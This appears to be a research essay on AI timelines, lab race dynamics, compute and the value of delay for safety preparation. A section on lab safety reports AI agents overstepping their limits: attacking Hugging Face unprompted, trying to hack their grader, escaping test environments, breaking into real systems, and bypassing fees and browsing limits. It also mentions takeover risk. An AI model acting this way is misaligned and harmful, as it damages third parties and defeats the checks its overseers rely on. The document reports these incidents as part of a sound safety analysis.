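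How long a change lasts also matters. A cap or a wait lasts through all of takeoff, so its opposite is a lasting speedup, such as a permanent improvement in how a lab uses its chips. A product launch that brings in one extra round of funding is more like the lucky discovery that puts a lab three days ahead.

### Why labour and compute count differently

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offers a formula simple enough to work by hand. He takes the rate at which a lab improves its algorithms to be proportional to

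labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means serial labour, the speed at which everyone at the company works. If all employees worked four times as fast with the same compute, algorithms would improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But Greenblatt attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

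To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times faster, which takes about 5.3 times the labour. By the same formula, the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI corresponds to researchers working about 3.7 times faster. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also finds 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. Doubling progress would take 21 times the labour with an exponent of 0.3, or 3.7 times with 0.7.

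By this formula, 10% more serial labour at the historical pace makes algorithms improve 5.4% faster and speeds up overall progress by 3.6%. If better algorithms have already doubled the pace of progress, they account for a larger share of it, and the same 10% speeds it up by 4.5%. Hiring adds less. Greenblatt thinks a company with more people is much less productive than one whose existing staff work proportionally faster, because newcomers duplicate effort and many tasks must be done in sequence.

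Adding 10% more compute for experiments makes algorithms improve 4.4% faster, slightly less than the gain from adding 10% more labour. Adding 10% more of both makes them improve 10% faster. Each input helps more when the lab has plenty of the other, so a new researcher helps most at a lab with spare chips.

This formula leaves out two other uses of compute: training the final models and running the AI systems that do a growing share of the research. Using the exponent of 0.78 from the simulated tenfold cut, 10% more compute across all of these uses speeds up overall progress by about 7.7%, roughly twice the gain from 10% more labour. The two figures come from different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The ratio probably rises during takeoff, when AI labour becomes abundant and a shortage of compute for experiments limits research.

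Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies Greenblatt's formula to METR's finding that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up. He argues that when researchers become more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. If Anthropic did so, part of the gain that METR credited to AI came from chips, and AI's share falls below half. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times faster takes 5.3 times the labour if research compute stays the same, but only 2.5 times the labour if that compute also grows 2.5 times. This argument depends on the growth in compute, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. Even so, estimates based on labour alone leave out the extra compute that a company has reason to give more productive researchers.

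It also matters where extra compute goes. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Giving safety researchers more compute delays new capabilities if the compute comes from capabilities research, but not if it would otherwise have served customers. Likewise, a data centre built purely to serve users does not bring new capabilities forward unless the revenue pays for more research. Gan's model does not cover that exception because the lab has a committed stock of compute, but funding research through revenue may be the main way a popular product speeds up a lab.

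### If compute sets the pace

Some forecasters doubt that labour matters much at all. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that METR's time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady exponential rates. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. It follows that the two growth rates are proportional:

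growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Even after allowing for human researchers, halving only the growth of compute still reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute varies. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon across both families, and about 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The paper describes this result as consistent with its theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

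They then used OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone slips by seven years. Harder milestones slip further here because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing fast, but makes more of the progress toward the harder ones after growth slows.

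The proportional rule can be used to estimate acceleration, but faster growth in compute has to be distinguished from a one-off boost. If the growth rate of compute is 10% higher until AGI arrives, the remaining time shrinks by about 9%, which is eleven months out of ten years or 41 days out of 15 months. If an investor instead gives a lab a single boost that leaves it 10% above its usual trend, and compute grows 180% a year as in ronbodkin's model, the lab reaches each level of compute about 34 days earlier, however far away AGI is. A short timeline therefore reduces the time saved by faster growth but leaves the time saved by a one-off boost almost unchanged, provided the compute arrives in time for the lab to use it.

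Whitfill and colleagues deliberately rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. The AI Futures Model allows one. If Whitfill and colleagues were right, extra researchers would hardly change the date of AGI, and investment would be almost the only marginal acceleration worth worrying about. METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up is evidence against their assumption, though weaker evidence if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute.

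### How much rests on the forecasters' guesses

The assumed rate at which AI's research taste improves is disputed, and it can change the value of a speed-up several times over. In his variant of the AI Futures Model, ronbodkin splits research taste into the ability to find small-scale results that still work at full scale, which is easy to measure and so easy to train, and the ability to judge whether a measured gain has real value, which is much harder to check. He assumes the second ability improves by 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, compared with 3 in the AI Futures Model. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both abilities improve by 3.

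Those dates were about 27 months and seven months away when he published in mid-November 2026. A lasting 1% speed-up brings the later date forward by about eight days and the earlier one by about two. Nobody has measured how fast AI's judgement of real value improves, so both dates remain possible.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises the time horizons on which these forecasts rest. He compared benchmark-based estimates of the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time with data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost three years at one doubling every seven months.

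This does not mean that the AI Futures Model is off by three years. Its forecasters choose the benchmark horizon at which AI could replace a coding staff, and they can set it high to allow for benchmark tasks being tidier than real ones. The gap is a problem only if they set it too low. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the benchmark trend had implied. If that continues, no fixed threshold would correct the error, and forecasts of AGI in 2027 would be too early. A lasting 1% change in speed would then shift AGI's arrival by more days than the AI Futures Model implies.

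### One lab standing in for the whole field

The delays in the table apply to a leading lab, or to an industry that acts together. Anthropic's 14-day wait is so far an experiment by one company, so it can gain the world no more time than Anthropic's lead. If OpenAI were ten days behind and carried on as before, a 37-day delay at Anthropic would gain the world only ten days.

Labs also learn from each other, which the simulations mostly leave out. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from (use as teachers for their own models) and worse algorithms to steal. A US slowdown would therefore slow China as well. Conversely, a careful lab that improves its model may also speed up its rivals, so its lead would grow by less than the simulations show. This also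 changes the example of the 14-day wait, because OpenAI might reach superintelligence slightly later if it had less to learn from Anthropic.

Rivals may also respond deliberately by raising more money, moving compute from customers to research, or shortening their tests. Models that assume a single lab and a fixed path for compute don't include these responses, so researchers have to estimate them separately.

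## Is a careful lab's speed cheaper when the race is already fast?

People who think it is cheaper usually reason in three steps:

1. Rivals will reach AGI soon whatever the careful lab does, and would make most of its discoveries themselves, so its extra speed moves the date by days or weeks.
2. The same speed can still change who gets there first, because the leading labs are close together.
3. With a year or two left, no better leader is likely to appear. A safer company, a government project or a treaty would take years to build, so one of today's companies will be in front.

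Suppose, for illustration, that two labs are equally likely to reach AGI first, and that the gap between their arrival dates has a standard deviation of about four months. If one lab speeds up by a week, its chance of finishing first rises from 50% to just over 52%. AGI arrives only about half a week sooner on average, because that lab sets the date only when it finishes first. If AGI were ten years away, the standard deviation might be two years, and the same week would add less than half a percentage point to the lab's chance of finishing first.

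The order of the labs changes over a few years. OpenAI set the pace when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, but by September 2026 Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning.

### How its defenders put it

In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor description of the AI race because too many of the players do not want to slow down. Many people who worry about AI do see the race that way, with every company preferring to slow down and continuing only because the others do. Karnofsky thinks some players may be content with a 10% chance of destroying the world if they also get a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He expects that the players who do not want to slow down would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of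 winning and an easier time recruiting.

Wiblin asked whether the remaining companies would relax a little if they had one fewer competitor. Karnofsky expected AI progress to slow, but mostly because Anthropic's researchers would no longer be contributing to it. Even if everyone who shares his worries left, he predicted only "a slight slowing down", since others would pick up the money and much of the talent. He gave no number, but a 10% slowdown, for example, would add about seven weeks to a 15-month timeline and 13 months to a ten-year one. Karnofsky would like slower progress, all else equal, but he thinks this exit would do harm overall.

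The harm would come from lost influence. A frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, and it can attract recruits by being responsible, so that competitors have to match it. It can also tell the public how its models behave. Karnofsky thinks a company does all of this better with the most powerful or most popular models. He compares the cheap measures to the cage-free egg pledges that campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy won from food companies. The companies kept perhaps half of those pledges, or somewhat more, which he counts as a success because the aim was to improve a bad situation.

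This requires only that Anthropic be competitive in the years before AGI, not that it reach AGI first. Karnofsky is not a neutral judge, as he told Wiblin. He works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president and one of its founders.

Joe Carlsmith takes a similar view, with more misgivings, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote it in November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. His first-pass view is that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. He thinks frontier companies are well placed to run alignment research on the newest models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour and support regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He weighs these benefits against its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without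 Anthropic, but adds that a fair comparison has to ask what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

Carlsmith also sees a double-digit chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in that. He does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify building it with today's knowledge. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else will build it anyway. Building it for that reason is still second best, because companies and governments could in principle agree to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know far more about doing it safely. He wants Anthropic to support such an agreement, and he thinks a time may come when it should leave the race even if its competitors do not.

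Amodei accepts the least of the argument. He denies that the Race to the Top means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so he is left defending influence over rivals. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose it. He reports that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He says the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

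Amodei does argue, however, that it matters which countries finish first. He opposes halting AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Short timelines weaken the recruiting mechanism because it works through rounds of hiring and changes in company policy, and few of those fit into 15 months. A faster race has also moved Amodei away from the idea that speed does little harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down, one of which was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer.

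### A two-month lead, with numbers

Suppose a careful lab is due to reach AGI in month 16 and its rival in month 18. The lab plans to stop just short of AGI and put its staff and chips into safety work until the rival is about to finish. It gets two months of that work, and AGI arrives in month 18. Now suppose a push, such as a large investment, moves the lab's due date from month 16 to month 15.

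If the rival is unaffected, the lab can spend three months on safety instead of two, and AGI still arrives in month 18. If the rival learns enough from the lab's progress to arrive in month 17.5, the lead grows only to 2.5 months and AGI comes half a month sooner. If the rival copies everything, it arrives in month 17, the lead stays at two months, and the world loses a month without the lab gaining any time for safety.

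In every case the push removes one ordinary month of preparation and adds, at best, one month of lead time. A month of lead time should be worth more than an ordinary month, because the lab can study nearly finished systems and give most of its resources to that work. The last column shows how much more it must be worth for the push to reduce risk. The table also covers a lab that uses only part of its lead before finishing AGI.

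| Rival arrives | Share of lead spent | AGI without push | AGI with push | Extra safety time | Ordinary months a lead month must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | All | 18 | 18 | 1 month | 1 |
| Month 17.5 | All | 18 | 17.5 | 0.5 months | 2 |
| Month 18 | Half | 17 | 16.5 | 0.5 months | 2 |
| Month 17.5 | Half | 17 | 16.25 | 0.25 months | 4 |
| Month 17 | All | 18 | 17 | None | No value is enough |
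| Month 18 | None | 16 | 15 | None | No value is enough |

Most hires or investments could not save nearly as much as one month out of 16, but the last column would be the same for a push that saved a day.

The example also shows that a lab cannot use the same months of lead both for extra safety work and for staying ahead. If it spends the whole lead on safety, it finishes at the same time as its rival and gives up most of the advantage of being first, while keeping the lead means doing none of the extra safety work. People who credit a careful lab with both benefits are counting some of the same months twice.

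The safety work also doesn't protect anyone from the rival's AGI unless the rival adopts it or the careful lab's own systems can defend against careless ones. Amodei expects such systems to be among the best tools for that defense. Karnofsky hopes that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. Both outcomes are more plausible if the careful lab is still ahead when the rival builds AGI.

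### Does the lead exist, and would the lab spend it?

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far apart the American labs are. Karpf's evidence that Anthropic is winning is its two profitable quarters in a row and its success against OpenAI in OpenAI's own business. But when a lab reaches AGI depends more on its unreleased models and research methods than on commercial success, and Anthropic kept private most of METR's best evidence about Anthropic's research speed.

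A rival's accidents can also create a lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace may therefore slow a lab little or not at all. If the rival in the example slipped to month 19 after such a setback, the careful lab would gain a month of lead without speeding up, and AGI could arrive a month later.

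Anthropic's record of giving up its lead is mixed. Amodei says it has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to follow its mission. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic made sacrifices in the past to avoid pushing the frontier, but notes some evidence that early investors came away thinking it had committed to this, which would be at odds with its current policy. He distrusts any account of Anthropic's good influence that depends on choices that would badly hurt it commercially, and he wishes he were more confident that it would leave the race when it should. Karpf goes further. He thinks technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable unless regulation changes the incentives, and he does not want AI companies to police themselves.

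Anthropic's 14-day wait is the clearest commitment so far. The 37-day delay that Gould and Bostock simulated for it would use a little over half of a two-month lead. That puts Anthropic near the "half" rows of the table, where a month of lead time has to be worth two to four ordinary months. This placement is generous, because nothing requires anyone to spend the 14 days on safety research.

### Is the careful lab safer?

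The lead a careful lab gains from extra speed reduces risk only if that lab would be a safer leader than the one it displaces (the term g in the accounting above). In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic interfered with real computer systems during tests.

OpenAI's incidents were worse. In the one that alarmed Amodei, a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack was unrelated to their task. Agents also tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

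Parrack lists further cases from the same summer. OpenAI's agents used a German software wiki as their message board. In Australia, they entered a non-public Medicare statistics site and an app for parks in New South Wales. OpenAI has sent notices about its agents' misaligned behaviour to more than 100 organisations.

Claude has also broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all from security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch, and staff found the fourth case only while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked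 out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious. Few companies would search so widely, although the result relies on Claude to judge its own behavior.

In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had switched off the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's general-release models, as is usual when measuring cyber ability.

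Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in the documents it publishes with each new model, so it knew of them but had not fixed them before the incidents came to light.

Milder behaviour continued into the autumn's reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude:

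- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- got around a token or a fee that restricted access to data
- used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its browsing tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

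The comparison of severity favours Anthropic, so g is probably positive, but the evidence is weak. Much of the judgement about severity comes from Anthropic and its chief executive. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will also find more minor incidents than one that searches a few thousand, so a longer list may reflect more care. OpenAI's agents also escaped from their test environments, while Claude's break-ins happened after people had connected it to the internet, by mistake or on purpose. Nobody has published results for both companies' models under the same conditions.

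Candour is easier to check against the facts, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report counts against Anthropic's candour. As Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private report's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public could not see that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above 2.

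The same episode is also evidence in Anthropic's favor, because METR learned of the private wording only through access Anthropic gave it, and Anthropic allowed it to publish the criticism. The terms of access also improved during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report. The reviewers had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working with Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Claude. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that the redactions kept it from discussing.

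In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts with the ongoing access of an employee, without waiting for other companies. By November, a White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. That looks like a race to the top, although the attack on Hugging Face may have contributed as much to the accord. If the race to the top works, it also weakens the argument based on who leads. The more rivals copy Anthropic's practices, the less it matters which company is in front, and the smaller g becomes.

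### If the best practice is still not good enough

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that pressure through recruits usually has good effects, and that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own expense. But he calls Anthropic's idea of the top in a "race to the top" on safety "woefully inadequate". He argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, the company induces rivals to join both races. If even the best safety practice would probably fail, the safety race gains little and the race to superintelligence does a great deal of harm. Since Amodei concedes that a company can race to the top from second place, Mowshowitz sees no need for Anthropic to lead both races.

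Even if best practice is inadequate, g can still be large. In a purely illustrative example, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and around 40% if the US government caps the risk each company can run while the country stays ahead of China. Careful behaviour would then remove 35 points of risk and still leave far more than anyone should accept. But those 35 points come from rules that bind every company throughout takeoff, and one careful lab with a lead of a few months would achieve less.

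In a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, one safety researcher put the chance of AI takeover at about 40% overall, and at perhaps 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead. That puts g very roughly at 20 points, though part of the difference comes from the lead itself and would not apply to a lab that was barely ahead. Karnofsky thinks there is roughly an even chance that things go well even if humanity stays reckless, so a perfectly safe leader could remove at most about 50 points of risk. If g is 20, a push that raises the careful lab's chance of leading by two percentage points removes 0.4 points of risk. If g is 5, which is closer to Mowshowitz's objection, the same push removes 0.1 points.

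Much of the disagreement about g is about whether alignment research on existing models will work. People who expect it to succeed want safety-minded researchers working at the frontier, where the newest models are. People who expect it to fail see less difference between the labs and would rather have more time to find a better approach.

### China as the counterfactual leader

In his September essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of the lead that American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes this limit and disputes it. Amodei argues that if democracies slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, run the alignment risks that American companies take care to prevent, and gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. If such a project would otherwise lead, g would be large,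 and American speed would be worth a good deal of lost time.

*America and China*, Dan Wang's article for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead over China in AI models at only six to nine months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it probably the most capable Chinese model. Moonshot claims it is comparable to the best American models.

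Parrack argues that the real American advantage is computing power, about nine times as much as China's, rather than better models. Wang's figure is about seven times. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at ten times in 2025 and estimated that it was worth one to two years of progress. One leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

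By these figures, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice that much for research, it would work about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese lab and still have more than 40% of its compute left. Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models stayed level, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

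If this is right, China is a poor reason for a careful American lab to go faster, since the US could slow down and remain ahead. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models and says the main task for the US and its allies is to avoid squandering their lead in it. If Anthropic went faster, it would then mostly take the lead from OpenAI or Google, so the g that matters is the difference between American companies.

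The researcher who gave the 20% estimate doubts a compute lead would gain so much time. He agrees that democracies could match an adversary's compute for capabilities and put the rest into safety. But once AI automates AI research, progress may be so fast that even cutting research compute five- or tenfold would gain little calendar time. He also thinks the companies' security is weak enough for a capable state to steal their best models.

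Parrack concedes the danger of theft, which could wipe out the American lead overnight, and wants to use slower progress to improve security. Short timelines make that loss harder to repair. If China drew level by stealing a model, an American lab working 1.9 times as fast would need almost seven months to get six months ahead again, which is nearly half of a 15-month timeline but a small part of a ten-year one. A careful lab's extra speed would not help much, because a thief would take a better model.

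Bauschard disputes the idea of a national lead. A country can be ahead in frontier models and behind in robotics, energy or manufacturing, and drones need factories as well as software. He also warns that a large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, according to which Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Shorter timelines would make Beijing think it had even less time. The danger would come from the size of the American lead, so a careful lab's speed would add to it as much as a reckless lab's.

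## Is each lost month more costly when AGI is near?

One reason to think a lost month matters more when AGI is near is that it is a larger share of the time left. That share is about 7% if AGI is 15 months away, and less than 1% if it is ten years away. Much of the preparation also takes a minimum amount of time. A legislature has to draft a law, pass it and hire people to enforce it. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, even with the company's cooperation.

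Some kinds of preparation take too long to fit into a short timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives the example of recruiting high-school and college students into AI safety, which is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035. The same is true of backing candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach influential posts, and of building a community of safety researchers in China. Extra money cannot easily make up for the missing time. According to the note, safety work on a short timeline will probably lack skilled people rather than funds, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well with little time to start projects and train staff.

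All of this is good evidence that the world will be poorly prepared if AGI comes soon, but it does not show that one more month would help much. A bridge that takes ten years to build can't be used after 15 months or after 16. The harm from losing a month depends on how much that month would have raised the chance of being ready, not on its share of the time left.

### A steady decline in risk

An early analysis, McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), treated every month of alignment research as equally useful. McAleese asked when superintelligence should arrive to minimise the total risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing such a disaster, and thought the chance might be 90% or more with no alignment research at all. He also guessed that each further year of research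 would remove about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

McAleese chose a straight line because he saw some factors that slow progress and others that speed it up. Researchers solve the easier problems first, which slows later progress. But the number of researchers grows, and their work becomes more relevant as they become surer which techniques will produce superintelligence. He called both the line and its slope very uncertain.

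On this line, losing a month adds about 0.08 points of risk whether AGI is 15 months or ten years away. A lasting speed-up therefore adds less risk when timelines are short, because it removes fewer days. Making the whole field 1% faster adds about 0.01 points on a 15-month timeline and about 0.1 points on a ten-year one.

McAleese also compared that one point a year with the other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might prevent. Nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and natural pandemics together add about 0.003 points of existential risk a year, roughly 300 times less. Using estimates by Toby Ord, he put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other risky new technologies at about 8% this century. That is 0.08 points a year if spread evenly, still far below the gain from a year of alignment research. He therefore favoured delay until another year of research would reduce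 the risk from AI by less than the other dangers would add. He thought it might be better to speed up if new technologies turned out to be more dangerous than AI.

The straight line is convenient, but by McAleese's figures it implies that delaying superintelligence by a year from early 2028 would lower the risk only from about 44% to 43%. Few people now working on the problem think its difficulty is so evenly spread. Some believe the essential work could be finished within a couple of years, and others believe it has hardly begun.

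### The readiness curve

An S-shaped curve can represent both beliefs. Let P(t) be the chance that the world is ready if AGI arrives t months from now:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − M)/s))

- M is the month by which there is an even chance of being ready.
- s describes how uncertain that date is. The chance of being ready is about 12% at 2s months before M and 88% at 2s months after it.

The value of one more month is the slope of the curve:

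slope = P(1 − P) / s

If readiness is yes or no, the slope at month 15 is the chance that the work would be finished in about that month. Losing the month does harm only in that case, because the outcome would be the same if the work were already complete or still years from completion.

Suppose preparation needs about two years, with M = 24 and s = 6. Month 15 is nine months before M, or 1.5 times s, so P is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. The slope is 0.18 × 0.82 / 6, or about 2.5 percentage points a month. Now suppose preparation needs about ten years, with M = 120 and s = 18. Month 15 is 105 months before M, so P is about 0.3% and the slope is about 0.016 percentage points a month.

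These values of M and s are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. The table applies them to AGI arriving in month 15 (early 2028) and in month 84 (late 2033). The last column gives the cost of making the whole field 1% faster until AGI arrives. That speedup shortens the first timeline by 0.15 months and the second by 0.84 months.

| Preparation needs | AGI arrives | Chance of being ready | Value of one more month | Cost of a lasting 1% speed-up |
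|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two years | Month 15 | 18% | 2.5 points | 0.37 points |
| About two years | Month 84 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.001 points | Under 0.001 points |
| About ten years | Month 15 | 0.3% | 0.016 points | 0.002 points |
| About ten years | Month 84 | 12% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |

A lost month matters most when AGI arrives at about the time the work would have been finished, so short timelines make it matter more only if they bring the arrival date closer to that point. On the two-year curve, a lost month matters more than 3,000 times as much if AGI arrives at month 15 as it does if AGI arrives at month 84, while on the ten-year curve it matters about one thirty-sixth as much. Treating each month as a share of the time before AGI would give a ratio of 5.6 (84/15) on either curve.

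The risk that each lost month adds, v, is the slope of the readiness curve multiplied by how much more likely a catastrophe is when AGI arrives before the world is ready. If a catastrophe is 50 percentage points more likely in an unready world, a month lost at month 15 adds about 1.2 points of risk on the two-year curve and 0.008 points on the ten-year curve. The worked example in the opening section used 0.2 points.

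The curve also gives partial preparation no value, which is too pessimistic. Good security and monitoring would reduce some risks even if alignment remained unsolved. The benefits of such work look more like McAleese's straight line, so a month lost under short timelines probably does more harm than the ten-year curve implies.

### How long does preparation take?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a delay would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He compares studying those models to learn about alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well.

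Eli Lifland argues, in reply to Amodei's November essay, that making the risk very small would take many years. He does not think anyone is "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. He took the essay to imply that American companies could make the risk very small by slowing down on their own. The lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks is needed, so he concludes that the slowdown probably has to be international.

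Much of the gap between them corresponds to the gap between the two curves. The table gives the chance of being ready if AGI is due in month 15 and something delays it.

| Delay | Preparation needs about two years | Preparation needs about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0.3% |
| One year | 62% | 0.6% |
| Two years | 92% | 1.1% |
| Five years | Over 99.9% | 8% |
| Ten years | Over 99.9% | 70% |

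Amodei's claim makes sense only if something like the middle column is right. On the ten-year curve, two extra years would leave the world almost as unprepared as before.

Amodei and Lifland also use different standards. Amodei's "greatly reduce" is a weaker goal than Lifland's "very small", and the last few percentage points of readiness take a long time even on the optimistic curve, which doesn't reach 99% until month 52, more than three years after AGI was due. Someone could agree with Amodei that two years would remove most of the danger and with Lifland that making the remainder very small takes longer than any American company's lead. But the two disagree about whether the first year or two would accomplish much.

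No experiment has settled whether a lost month matters more when AGI is near. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 post, estimates how much alignment work is complete, using as its baseline *List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known 2022 summary of why alignment is hard. The post notes that much of the progress is recent, since the field has grown and turned to aligning language models. On whether researchers will finish in time, given its author's own timelines, it concludes "Very likely not". This is one person's judgement, but it takes the recent progress into account.

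### What two Anthropic researchers said about time

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though not fake. He says researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

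Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which was then between three and a little over four years away. He also told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is a reason to think he is sincere, but it does not make him a better forecaster.

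Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was "not clearly on track to" solve it.

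Hubinger's statement about the plan is more useful here than his percentage. A team that could finish in two years would normally have an outline of the remaining steps, so the lack of one counts against the two-year curve. This is weak evidence, though, because research plans can come together quickly when a method starts to work, and Hubinger did not say how long the work would take. He and Amodei could both be right if Anthropic's problem is a lack of time.

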